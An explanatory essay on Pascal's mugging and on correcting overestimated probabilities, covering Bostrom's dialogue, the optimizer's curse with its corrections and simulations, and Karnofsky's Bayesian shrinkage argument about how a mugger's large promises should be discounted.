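# Correcting for overestimated probabilities when someone offers an enormous payoff

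## A mugger's promise and the two demands on any correction

Pascal's mugging is a problem in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. A stranger asks for something of modest value and promises an enormous reward. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but anyone who weighs outcomes by their probabilities in the standard way has to accept if the promised reward is large enough. One response is that people overestimate the probability of such rewards and should scale down an offer's apparent value before acting on it.

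The standard way of weighing outcomes is to maximize expected utility, where utility is a number that represents how good an outcome is. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, calculate the expected utility of a choice by listing the possible outcomes, multiplying the value of each by its probability, and adding the results. Suppose a stall at a fair charges $4 for one coin toss and pays $10 for heads. For sums this small, dollars can serve as a measure of utility. Heads contributes ½ × 10 = 5 and tails contributes nothing, so the toss is worth 5 and costs 4, and an expected utility maximizer plays. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the theory began with monetary gambles like this one, and theorists later extended it to other consequences, such as carrying an umbrella in the sunshine.

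The arithmetic works the same way however small the probability is. If utility keeps rising in proportion to the prize, a one-in-a-billion chance of a prize worth ten billion has twice the expected utility of the coin toss.

### Bostrom's case

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, told the story as a short dialogue between Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger proposes that Pascal hand over his wallet now and get back a multiple of its contents tomorrow. Pascal puts the chance that the man will keep his word at 1 in 1,000. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the contents, which looks like a good deal at those odds. Pascal still declines. The wallet holds 10 livres, and he thinks the mugger is much less likely to return with 20,000 livres than with 100.

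So the mugger changes his story. He now has magical powers, he says, and can grant any finite amount of happiness. Before naming a reward he asks how probable Pascal thinks it is that he has these powers and will use them to keep whatever promise he makes that night. Pascal answers one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. Only then do they settle the units. The 10 livres are worth one happy day to Pascal, which counts as 1 unit of utility. A promise of 10¹⁶ happy days would therefore be an even trade, and the mugger, who feels generous, promises 10¹⁸:

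10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100

Pascal hands over his wallet because he gives up 1 unit of expected utility to gain 100. If he met such a mugger every day, and each had an independent 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest, he would wait an average of about 27 trillion years for one to keep his promise, or about two thousand times the age of the universe.

The mugger's argument depends on Pascal's values. Pascal counts 2,000 happy days as exactly twice as good as 1,000, sets no upper limit on utility, and rejects both risk aversion and any discount for delay. An upper limit on utility would block the argument, because at some point a longer promise would add almost nothing. The argument needs only a finite reward, unlike the original Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument for believing in God, which relies on an infinite one. Critics of the wager can object to the infinity, but when Bostrom's Pascal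 tries this, the mugger answers that his powers are finite.

The mugger's trick is to ask for a probability before he names the payoff. If Pascal states a probability *p* and values his wallet at *c*, the mugger needs only to promise more than *c*/*p*, which he can do for any *p* above zero. If Pascal had said 10⁻³⁰, a promise of 10³² days would have bought the wallet on the same terms. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, compare this to a contest in which each player names a number and the higher one wins, so whoever goes second can always win. Pascal had the right instinct when he turned down the 20,000 livres, since he let the probability fall as the promise grew. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, observed that the mugger never contests that reasoning but avoids it by asking for one probability that covers every promise he might make.

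Hiller and Hasan extend the conversation by having Pascal offer a formula instead of a single number, in which the chance of receiving *x* days of bliss is 1 in 10⁶ × (*x* + 1,000). Whatever the mugger promises, the expected gain then stays below a millionth of a day. The mugger responds by producing a boss, who declares that for a promise of *x* days, 2ˣ further muggers are silently promising the same. Pascal's expected utility, summed over all the promises he might face, now grows without limit. Multiplying the sum by a tiny probability that the boss is serious does not help, because a fixed fraction of an unlimited sum is still unlimited. Pascal can switch to a formula whose probabilities fall faster as the promise grows, but his only reason for doing so is to avoid giving up his wallet.

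Hiller and Hasan's solution is that Pascal has counted only one side. Someone else in the alley might reward him with 10¹⁸ happy days for refusing, and if that is just as likely, the two remote prospects cancel. They add that a being with such powers would hardly bother with a wallet, so the request is itself evidence against the story. Both points are sensible, but the prospects cancel only if their probabilities are almost exactly equal. With 10¹⁸ days at stake on each side, a difference of more than 10⁻¹⁸ between the two probabilities is enough to outweigh the wallet. That is one per cent of the figure Pascal gave, and with a larger promise, an even smaller difference would be enough.

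Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, had named the problem in a 2007 blog post, as Bostrom acknowledges. He worried about a common formal rule that makes a hypothesis less probable the longer its shortest description. Under this rule, probabilities can fall far more slowly than promised payoffs grow, because a short phrase can name a number too large to write out. Bostrom's mugger promises a small payoff compared with such numbers, and in *Pascal’s Muggle*, Yudkowsky (2013) says he would happily put the chance that a random stranger has such powers below 10⁻¹⁸. The stranger in the 2007 post also makes a threat, whereas Bostrom's makes an offer. *Pascal’s Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a later forum post, points out that a policy of ignoring all threats therefore deals only with Yudkowsky's version.

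### Misjudging a very small probability

So far, nobody in the story has asked whether 10⁻¹⁶ was the right probability. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) takes up this question in a sequel, where a friend named Arnauld warns Pascal that a gang of such muggers works the streets. Arnauld distinguishes two probabilities that the earlier dialogue conflated. The evidential probability is the one that Pascal's evidence supports, whether or not he works it out correctly. The estimated probability is the figure he arrives at when he judges the offer in a dark alley, with a stranger talking at him.

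Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 10⁻¹⁹ and Pascal estimates 10⁻¹⁶. The promise of 10¹⁸ days then seems to be worth 100 units but is worth only 0.1, a tenth of the wallet. His estimate is too high by a factor of a thousand, or three orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Few people could say how holding a belief at one of these probabilities feels different from holding it at the other, yet Pascal's decision depends on which one he uses.

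Errors of this kind are easier to handle in log odds. The log odds of a probability *p* are the logarithm, here to base 10, of *p*/(1 − *p*). An even chance has log odds of 0, a probability of 0.99 has about 2, and a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ has about −16. For tiny probabilities, the log odds almost equal the exponent in the power of ten, so Pascal's mistake changes the log odds from about −19 to about −16. Log odds have no upper or lower limit, which makes them a natural scale for describing how far off an estimate may be.

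A prior is the distribution of values or probabilities that a person expects before seeing a particular estimate. In Russell's sequel, Pascal can form one before he leaves home. He supposes the next mugger's probability of being honest might be 10⁻¹², 10⁻²⁰, or some other small value, depending on how the stranger looks. If he then estimated 10⁻⁶ for an unusually persuasive magician, he would have reason to suspect his own judgement, because that is a million times the highest value he had named. Writers also use "prior probability" to mean the probability of a single claim before the evidence for it comes in.

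### A theoretical and a practical problem

Russell's Arnauld draws a further distinction, and much confusion about Pascal's mugging comes from ignoring it. The theoretical problem is that, for any probability above zero, some finite promise is large enough to justify a sacrifice. Better estimates do not remove this problem. Suppose Pascal allows for his errors by multiplying every such expected utility by a scale factor of one thousandth. He will now turn down 10¹⁸ days, since the corrected value is 0.1. But the correction only raises the promise needed to tempt him from just over 10¹⁶ days to just over 10¹⁹, and a mugger who knows about it will offer 10²⁰. The same is true of any scale factor that stays fixed as the promise grows, however severe.

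In practice, the problem arises even without a mugger, when honest people who want to do good compare projects they understand well with long shots, which they may misjudge by large factors. Arnauld imagines twenty-first-century benefactors who could hand out nets against fever but instead fund a speculative attempt to build machines that would help far more people. In an example with invented numbers, a sum of money would save 10 lives if spent on nets, while the speculative project has an estimated one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion. The project looks a hundred times better. But if the evidential probability is one in a billion, the project saves one life in expectation, and the nets are ten times better.

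A finite correction can work here because the number of lives at stake is fixed at a billion and does not grow in response to the benefactor's caution. A scale factor of one thousandth gives the right answer in this example and continues to do so. The difficulty is knowing which factor to use, since discounting an accurate estimate a thousandfold would be just as bad an error in the opposite direction.

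Some cases fall between the two. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour (2021) describes a mugger who claims no magic and appeals instead to plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action changes it. The probabilities are still tiny and the stakes vast, but Pascal can no longer dismiss the mugger's story as a lie about the Seventh Dimension.

### What a correction has to do

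A correction should resist exploitation by an adaptive mugger, someone who learns Pascal's estimated probability or his decision rule and then makes a promise large enough to get his wallet. This demand assumes more than it seems to, because a convinced expected utility maximizer will not admit that he is being exploited. When Arnauld warns Pascal that he will lose his wallet again tomorrow, Pascal is delighted, because another mugging means another surplus. Anyone who wants a correction has already judged that something is wrong with a policy of giving money to whoever names a big enough number. That judgement seems hard to resist, but it doesn't come from expected utility theory.

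A correction should also leave real large opportunities open, which rules out the simplest defence, always refusing. Suppose a dam above a city has a one-in-a-million chance of failing this year, a figure engineers derived from long records of similar dams, and a failure would kill 500,000 people. A repair that removed the risk would save half a life in expectation. If the same money would save a tenth of a life elsewhere, the repair is five times better. A council that refused every small chance of a huge benefit would be safe from muggers, but it would also turn down this repair.

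Refusal looks even worse when there is evidence that the offer is real. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky imagines a stranger who offers to save a googolplex of lives (10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰) for five dollars, and a listener who puts the prior probability of having so much influence at about one in a googolplex. The stranger tears open the sky above the street, but the listener still refuses, because no human experience could be strong enough evidence to overcome a prior that low. Evidence can overcome ordinary tiny probabilities. Someone who tosses a coin 54 times and writes down the result will rightly believe in a sequence whose prior probability was below 10⁻¹⁶. A good correction should still let evidence persuade people of claims that they first thought this improbable.

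Everyday life suggests that both demands can be met together. Francis, in a *Summary* of Beckstead and Thomas's paper, contrasts someone who runs out of toilet paper rather than risk being hit by a car on the way to the shops with someone who borrows from a loan shark on the strength of a lottery ticket. But Beckstead and Thomas show that the demands conflict at the extremes. They imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, and then keeps offering swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each trade looks excellent. After 50,000 of them, the holder has a probability below 10⁻²¹ of getting 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and dies that night.

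To avoid this end, one must either refuse some trade along the way, and so hold that no increase in the reward could make up for a tiny loss of probability, or give up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Correcting for overestimates doesn't help with the devil's tickets, because their probabilities are stated and no one misjudges them. It may help against a mugger, who offers only his word, because Pascal can deny that the probability of the mugger keeping his promise stays the same as the promised reward grows.

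A correction can therefore act in several places, which can be illustrated with Bostrom's numbers. Pascal can correct the estimate, treating his 10⁻¹⁶ as unreliable and lowering it to, say, 10⁻¹⁹, which makes the offer worth less than his wallet. He can change the prior, so that a promise ten times as large starts out ten times less probable and the mugger gains nothing by raising it. He can keep the probability and change the decision rule, for instance by counting anything below one in ten billion as zero. Or he can plan in advance how to treat whatever probability he estimates when he meets the mugger. Russell insists that this last option is separate from the rest, because whenever Pascal expects his estimates to err in one direction, what he should do given the strength of his evidence can differ from what he should plan to do on *estimating* that strength.

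## Why the best-looking option is usually overestimated

Pascal has reason to distrust a high estimate even if he underestimates as often as he overestimates. An option can reach the top of his list because it is good or because his error favoured it, and he can't tell which from the estimate alone. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that anyone who takes such estimates at face value and picks the highest should expect disappointment on average, an effect now known by the paper's title.

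### Two meanings of "unbiased"

The result sounds paradoxical because "unbiased" has two meanings. Suppose 600 projects cost the same, and half of them would save 10 lives while the other half would save 20. An evaluator's estimate for each project is 10 too low, exactly right or 10 too high, with equal probability. The projects then fall into these groups:

| True value | Estimate 0 | Estimate 10 | Estimate 20 | Estimate 30 | Average estimate |
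|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 lives | 100 projects | 100 projects | 100 projects | none | 10 |
| 20 lives | none | 100 projects | 100 projects | 100 projects | 20 |
| **Average true value** | 10 | 15 | 15 | 20 | |

Estimates are unbiased given the truth if, among projects with the same true value, the estimates average to that value. The evaluator's estimates meet this condition, since projects that save 10 lives have an average estimate of 10, and those that save 20 have an average estimate of 20. Estimates are unbiased given the estimate if, among projects with the same estimate, the true values average to that estimate. The evaluator's estimates don't meet this second condition, because projects with an estimate of 30 save only 20 lives on average, and projects with an estimate of 0 save 10.

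A donor sees only the estimate, so she needs projects rated at 30 to save 30 lives on average. She should expect such a project to save only 20, even though the evaluator has no tendency to exaggerate. The evaluator's errors cancel across all 600 projects, but not across the highly rated ones that a donor is likely to fund.

### The size of the disappointment

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's simplest example, in which three options are all worth 0. The estimates of their values have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. All three estimates fall below zero only one time in eight, so the highest is usually positive, and it averages 0.85. Whoever picks the option with the highest estimate still gets something worth 0, so the expected disappointment is 0.85.

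The expected disappointment grows with the number of options, though at a slowing rate. It is 0.56 with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. With thirty, it is about 2, according to a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig that Luke Muehlhauser quotes in his forum post *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*.

The general proof compares the winning estimate with the true value of the option that really is best. The winning estimate is at least as high as the estimate for that best option, which is right on average, so the winning estimate is on average at least as high as the best option's true value. The chosen option is worth no more than the best one, so the winning estimate is also, on average, at least as high as the chosen option's own true value. The average disappointment, meaning the amount by which the chosen option falls short of its estimate, is zero only if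 the estimates are certain to pick out the best option.

Three options of equal value are the worst case, because nothing real separates them. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options worth −Δ, 0 and Δ, so that Δ measures how far apart they truly are. A consultant named Tim Nieman alerted them to a mistake in the results, and Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to*, their own paper, published new figures:

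| Separation Δ | Disappointment as published in 2006 | Corrected in 2007 | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

Smith and Winkler attribute the mistake to an error in their simulation model. The old figures match a quantity that appears halfway through the proof, the gap between the winning estimate and the true value of the best option. They leave out what the chooser loses by sometimes taking a worse option. At a separation of 1.0, that loss averages 0.32, which is more than the total disappointment first published. The curse therefore fades more slowly than the 2006 paper suggested. Ben-Haim reprints the old, incorrect column.

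The curse is weaker when the estimates share errors. Suppose two options have equal true values, and each estimate is too high or too low by the same fixed amount with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the chooser takes that one. If the errors always agree, the winning estimate is too high only half the time, and the average disappointment is zero. Smith and Winkler give the example of several plans for developing one oil field, which all rely on the same guess about how much oil is there.

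This overestimation can occur even when Pascal meets only one mugger, because keeping his wallet is also an option. Suppose an offer is worth the same as the wallet, and the error in his estimate of the offer is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. He accepts whenever the error is positive, which is half the time, and he overestimates the offers he accepts by about 0.8 on average.

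### Choosing by posterior mean

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as noisy evidence and combine it with a prior using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence. This gives each option a posterior mean, which is the average of its true value given all the estimates. The chooser then ranks options by posterior mean instead of by raw estimate. The bottom row of the table of 600 projects shows the posterior means, so a donor who sees an estimate of 30 expects a true value of 20.

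*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof of why this removes the expected disappointment. For any set of estimates, an option's posterior mean is by definition its average true value across the cases where exactly those estimates turn up. The donor's choice depends only on the estimates, so she chooses the same option in all those cases, and its true value equals its posterior mean on average. This holds for every set of estimates, so it also holds overall. She would still get what she expected on average if she chose the option with the lowest posterior mean, or the third highest, instead of the highest.

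She also chooses better, because for any set of estimates, the option with the highest posterior mean has the highest average true value. No other way of using the same estimates can do better on average.

Both results depend on the prior and the error model being right. Suppose the donor believes that half the projects save 20 lives, but only 60 of the 600 do. The evaluator's errors are as before. Among the 200 projects with an estimate of 20, 180 now save 10 lives and 20 save 20, for an average of 11. The donor expects 15, so she overestimates even though she applied Bayes' rule correctly. She also overestimates if she thinks the evaluator is more accurate than he is, because she corrects too little.

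According to *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer*, people's priors are generally wider and flatter than the truth, so some disappointment remains after the correction. A very flat prior barely changes the estimates. Ben-Haim questions where the distributions would come from. He explores an alternative that doesn't use them and instead looks for the option that could tolerate the largest errors and still meet a minimum requirement. But he still has to specify how error-prone each estimate is compared with the others, so he avoids only part of the difficulty.

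A donor can avoid the expected disappointment without a prior if she has two independent estimates of every project, both unbiased given the project's true value. She uses one set of estimates to choose a project and the other to predict its value. The errors in the second set didn't affect the selection, so they still average to zero for the chosen project. However, her choice uses only half the information.

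### Unequal reliability

In a July 2026 blog post, *The optimizer's curse*, the statistician Andrew Gelman says that the curse is an over-optimistic valuation, not a bad decision. That is right when the options are equally uncertain and have the same prior, because the correction then lowers the high estimates without changing their order. When some estimates are much less reliable than others, choosing by the raw estimates also leads to worse decisions.

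A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates this with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labelled 50. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die and read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. The box labelled 60 looks best, but whoever picks it gets 5 fewer coins than they would have from the box labelled 50. The more unreliable boxes there are, the more likely it is that one of them has the highest label.

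Competition between firms produces the same pattern. *A normative theory of luck* describes a 1991 model by March in which firms differ in their average results and in how much those results vary. As the number of competitors grows, the top performer is increasingly likely to be the firm with the most variable results, whatever its average.

If nobody knows which estimates are reliable, a higher estimate can even indicate a lower true value. Suppose the true values of some projects are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 10 lives. Half the estimates are careful, with errors that have a standard deviation of 5, and half are careless, with a standard deviation of 50. A project with an estimate of 20 then saves about 8 lives on average, but one with an estimate of 40 saves fewer than 2. Careful estimates hardly ever reach 40, so an estimate that high almost certainly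 comes from a careless evaluator and carries little information. The average rises again for still higher estimates, but it doesn't get back to 8 until the estimate is more than 200.

Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, made this argument about people and traced the effect to noise and to self-reinforcing luck, where an early success makes later ones more likely. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, similarly concluded that a forecaster's correct call on an extreme event may be a sign of poor judgement. Stricter selection doesn't always help, because the average skill of those who survive it can rise at first and later fall, as Denrell, Liu and Le Mens found in *When More Selection is Worse* by modelling performance as skill plus noise.

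### Simulated charities

In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal tested the curse in February 2026 on an imaginary charity evaluator. Each intervention's true effect, in lives saved per million dollars, was drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100. The evaluator's errors had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 50. The evaluator ranked 30 interventions in each of 10,000 runs. The top estimate was typically about 50 lives too high, an overestimate of around 25%, but the top-ranked intervention had the highest true effect in a narrow majority of runs.

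For the next test, titotal made half the interventions speculative. Their true effects came from the same distribution as before, but their errors were four times as large, with a standard deviation of 200. An evaluator who took the highest estimate chose a speculative intervention 93% of the time. About 70% of the evaluator's choices between the best-looking speculative option and the best-looking well-evidenced one were wrong. The evaluator would have saved nearly twice as many lives by ignoring the speculative interventions.

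The Bayesian correction multiplied the well-evidenced estimates by 0.8 and the speculative ones by 0.2. These factors follow from the two spreads by a simple shrinkage formula. The evaluator then chose a well-evidenced intervention 90% of the time, was right in about 75% of cases, and saved more lives than with any uncorrected strategy. Ignoring speculative projects did slightly worse than correcting their estimates, because a speculative project occasionally has such a high estimate that it is still the best choice after an 80% cut.

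In further runs of the same model, when all 30 interventions have the larger errors, the evaluator would have to underestimate each one by about 350 lives on average to cancel the curse. Her estimates would then be too low about 95% of the time, which goes far beyond ordinary caution. Better evidence helps much more. The top-ranked intervention saves about 85 lives per million dollars when the errors have a standard deviation of 200, and about 181 when it is 50. A donor with $100 million could spend up to $53 million on that reduction in errors and still save as many lives. Spreading the money over several top-ranked interventions reduces the overestimate, but it also saves fewer lives when all the errors are equally large.

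The size of the overestimate also depends on the shape of the distributions. If the true effects have very long tails, so that a few interventions are enormously better than the rest, the overestimate nearly disappears, because the best option is too far ahead for an ordinary error to put another above it. Long-tailed errors make the overestimate larger, as titotal notes. With long shots, both the true effects and the errors may range over many orders of magnitude, and simulation can't show which has the longer tail in the real world.

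Unlike the simulated evaluator, real evaluators don't know the two spreads exactly, because they observe only estimates, which mix real differences with errors. They may also correct for the same thing twice. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, multiplies the measured benefit of deworming programmes by 0.13, because the evidence comes almost entirely from follow-ups to a single experiment. titotal thinks a further discount for the optimizer's curse would be a mistake there, since lucky trial results are one cause of the curse and the multiplier already allows for them. GiveWell makes no explicit correction for the curse and believes that its close scrutiny of top charities already reduces it. titotal finds this only partly convincing, because one intervention may remain far more uncertain than another after equal scrutiny.

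### Auctions and deliberate deception

The optimizer's curse is related to an older idea, the winner's curse in auctions. Thaler (1988) suggests demonstrating the winner's curse to a class by auctioning a jar of coins. The average bid will very probably be less than the coins are worth, but the winning bid will be more. The cause is again selection. *The Winner’s Curse and Linkage*, a textbook chapter, considers ten bidders who are each as likely to guess too high as too low. The chance that all ten guess too low is (½)¹⁰, or about 0.1%, so the highest guess is too high 99.9% of the time.

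The optimizer's curse is mathematically similar to the winner's curse in auctions, where many people estimate the value of one thing and the most optimistic of them buys it. The optimizer's curse needs only one person, who estimates many things and picks the one she was most optimistic about. A bidder has to allow for what his rivals' lower bids imply about his own. Pascal has no rival bidders, so the optimizer's curse applies to him rather than the winner's curse.

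Neither curse involves deception. Smith and Winkler stress that the disappointment comes from choosing the option with the highest estimate, not from bias in the estimates. A mugger, by contrast, tries to bias the estimate, and he can mislead even someone who considers only his offer. A second person's independent estimate deals with the selection problem, but it helps little if the mugger tells both people the same story.

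Deception also undermines the Bayesian correction. In titotal's model, multiplying speculative estimates by 0.2 works because the errors stay the same size after the evaluator adopts the rule. But a fundraiser who learns about the rule can inflate his claims to offset it, as a mugger can with any fixed scale factor. The error model then stops describing the claims the evaluator receives, so the correction is no longer guaranteed to work. To restore that guarantee, the evaluator would have to treat the size of a claim as evidence about the person making it, as Bostrom's Pascal did when he turned down the 20,000 livres.

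## Pulling an estimate back towards what is usual

Smith and Winkler proposed replacing each estimate with its posterior mean. When the prior and the errors both follow normal distributions, the posterior mean has a simple formula. Holden Karnofsky used that formula in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) to argue that a mugger gains nothing by promising more. Critics attacked his assumption of a normal prior, and they were largely right. His conclusion holds under much weaker assumptions, though not under all plausible ones.

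### The shrinkage formula

Suppose the true value *v* of an action comes from a normal prior with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. Someone produces an estimate *x*, which equals *v* plus a normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation *r*. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density of each possible *v* by the density of getting the estimate *x* if that *v* were true. The product is proportional to

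exp( −(*v* − *m*)²/2*s*² − (*x* − *v*)²/2*r*² )

The exponent is a quadratic in *v*, so the result is another normal curve, and its mean lies at its peak. At the peak the derivative of the exponent is zero, which means that (*v* − *m*)/*s*² = (*x* − *v*)/*r*². Solving for *v* gives the posterior mean:

*m* + (*x* − *m*) × *s*²/(*s*² + *r*²)

The corrected figure keeps the fraction *s*²/(*s*² + *r*²) of the estimate's distance from the prior mean. This movement towards the prior mean is called shrinkage. The multipliers in titotal's simulation came from the same fraction. With a prior spread (*s*) of 100, an error (*r*) of 50 gives 10,000/12,500 = 0.8, and an error of 200 gives 10,000/50,000 = 0.2.

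Karnofsky illustrated the formula with a prior mean of 0, a prior standard deviation of 1 and an estimate of 10. The corrected value is 10/(1 + *r*²). This gives 9.9 if the error has a standard deviation of 0.1, 5 if the standard deviation is 1, and about 0.1 if it is 10.

BeerAdvocate, a beer-rating website that Karnofsky described, did something very similar by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each at the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with a single five-star review therefore scored 3.78, and one with a hundred five-star reviews scored 4.88. Adding ten reviews is equivalent to using the shrinkage formula when the variance of a single review's error is ten times the variance in quality between beers. If restaurants were rated in the same way, one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars would score 4.70, and one with three reviews averaging 5 stars would score 3.97. BeerAdvocate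 gave no reason for choosing ten, and Karnofsky recalled that its rankings had changed dramatically when it lowered the number.

The same kind of correction works without normal curves. In *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, Kaas (2013) imagined a donation to a centre for inventing "metawidgets". The return is 0 with probability 0.4999, 1 with probability 0.5, and 100 with probability 0.0001. An analyst finds the right answer half the time and otherwise picks one of the three answers at random. This analyst is four times as likely to report 100 when the return really is 100 as when it isn't. A report of 100 therefore raises the probability of that return from 1 in 10,000 to about 4 in 10,000, and the donation is worth about 0.54. The same report from a much better analyst, who guesses only once in 10,000 cases, would raise the probability to about 75% and the value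 of the donation to about 75.

Kaas also warned against applying the correction twice. The formula requires an estimate that is unbiased given the truth, but many estimators have already toned down figures that looked too good. If a careful analyst shrinks a raw figure of 10 to 5 and reports the 5, a donor who shares the analyst's prior should accept it. If she mistakes the 5 for a raw figure and halves it again, she will undervalue the project.

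### Karnofsky's argument about the mugger

Karnofsky was writing against donors who rank charities by rough calculations and ignore how rough they are. Someone who reasons like this, he said, would let a child drown to save a $1,000 suit if he had a wild guess that the money could save two lives through medical research. The mugger is an extreme case of the same mistake. Karnofsky's mugger makes a threat instead of an offer, but the mathematics is the same, and the argument has four premises:

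1. Life experience gives a person a prior for how much good an action does. It is normal, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so one unit of value is one standard deviation.
2. Someone estimates that giving in to the mugger has an expected value of *X* units.
3. The estimate is so rough that the right figure could easily be 0 or 2*X*. Its error is normal, with a standard deviation of *X*.
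4. The estimate should be combined with the prior by Bayes' rule.

Putting *m* = 0, *s* = 1, *x* = *X* and *r* = *X* into the formula gives a corrected value of

*X*/(*X*² + 1)

For large *X* this is just under 1/*X*, so a larger claim counts for less. Karnofsky found this intuitive. A threat to harm one person unless he paid $10 would worry him more than a threat to harm a hundred, and a threat to harm an unimaginable number would hardly worry him.

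Bostrom's Pascal thought the mugger's offer was worth 100 units and his wallet was worth 1. If those units match Karnofsky's and the error is also 100, the corrected value of the offer is 100/10,001, or about 0.01, and Pascal keeps his wallet. The mugger can't change this by promising more. The corrected value is highest when *X* is 1, so the mugger does best with a modest claim, but even then the offer is worth only 0.5, which is less than the wallet.

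Karnofsky contrasted this with a discount that sounds very cautious. "Even if this analysis is 99.99% likely to be wrong," the reasoning goes, "the expected value is still enormous." This multiplies every claim by 0.0001, whatever its size:

| Claimed value *X* | After shrinkage, *X*/(*X*² + 1) | After a flat 99.99% discount |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.099 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
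| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 100 |

The two corrections give the same result for a claim of about 100 units. The flat discount reduces smaller, ordinary claims far too much and larger claims far too little. Karnofsky objected that people choose such discounts without considering how weak the estimate is, how strong the prior is, or how far apart the two are. In his model, the scale factor for a claim of a million units is about one in a trillion.

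The flat discount would be a correct use of Bayes' rule for someone who believed that the mugger's claim is either exactly right or worthless, and that the probability of its being right is 0.0001 however much he promises. Karnofsky's premises conflict with the second belief, because they imply that the probability of a true value near *X* falls sharply as *X* grows. A defender of the flat discount would want to know why the probability should fall that way.

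### How quickly the error grows

The third premise makes the error exactly as large as the claim. In a follow-up post, GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, Karnofsky explained that this keeps the chance that the right figure is zero or less the same for claims of any size. Taken by itself, a rough estimate of 5 with an error of 5 leaves a 16% chance of this, and so does an estimate of 500 with an error of 500. He thought the premise reasonable for back-of-the-envelope calculations, where a bigger answer is no extra reason to trust the method.

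Toby Ord, a philosopher who helped found the charity adviser Giving What We Can, doubted in the comments that the error should grow so fast. He suggested *X*/2 or √*X* instead. With an error of *X*/2, the corrected value is *X*/(1 + *X*²/4), which peaks at 1 instead of 0.5 and then falls as before. With an error of √*X*, it is *X*/(1 + *X*), which keeps rising but never reaches 1. If the error grows more slowly than √*X*, the corrected value rises without limit, so a normal prior alone does not stop the mugger from succeeding with a large enough promise.

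Another commenter, Ron Noble, objected that the model implies that a charity might do more harm the more promising it looks. If an estimate of 1,000 has an error of 1,000, then the estimate by itself leaves about a 2% chance that the charity does more than 1,000 units of harm. Karnofsky replied that this problem disappears if the model uses the logarithm of a charity's impact. He also defended the general shape of the curve, saying that if he had calculated that bed nets save a life for $0.0001, he would have concluded that he had made a mistake.

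In this model, a large claim can keep more of its value after correction if several independent estimates support it. Suppose a donor has *K* independent estimates, each equal to *X* with an error of *X*. Their average has an error of *X*/√*K*, and the corrected value becomes *KX*/(*K* + *X*²), which peaks at √*K*/2 when *X* is √*K*. Four estimates raise the highest possible corrected value from 0.5 to 1, and a hundred raise it to 5. Karnofsky concluded that when information is poor, donors should look for new ways to check a charity's story and worry less about which charity has the highest estimate. He added that different cost-effectiveness calculations are seldom independent, because they tend to share data and assumptions.

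A mugger could exploit this by misleading Pascal about the error in his estimate. If 10,000 accomplices repeated the mugger's claim and Pascal counted them as independent witnesses, the corrected value could rise to 50. The mugger could get the same result alone by persuading Pascal that his estimate is accurate to within 1%. The formula protects Pascal from the size of the promise only if he judges the error correctly.

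### Whether the prior is normal

Ord agreed with the principle of shrinkage. Someone who scores 150 on one IQ test should expect a lower score on the next, because the population average is 100 and some of the first result was probably luck. He didn't accept that the mugger's case calls for a normal prior, or for a lognormal one, in which the logarithm of the value is normal. The disagreement matters because the tails of a normal distribution are so thin that a value 10 standard deviations from the mean has a prior density about 10²² times lower than the mean.

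In a comment on the LessWrong copy of the post, Yudkowsky raised a related objection to Karnofsky's first illustration. He argued that a prior centred on 0 and an estimate of 10, each with a standard deviation of 1, can't both be right, because the chance of seeing an estimate of 10 or more would then be below one in a trillion. Someone who sees one should conclude that they have misunderstood something, rather than compromise on 5. The objection doesn't affect the argument about the mugger, because there the error grows with the claim, so an estimate of *X* is only about one standard deviation from what the model predicts.

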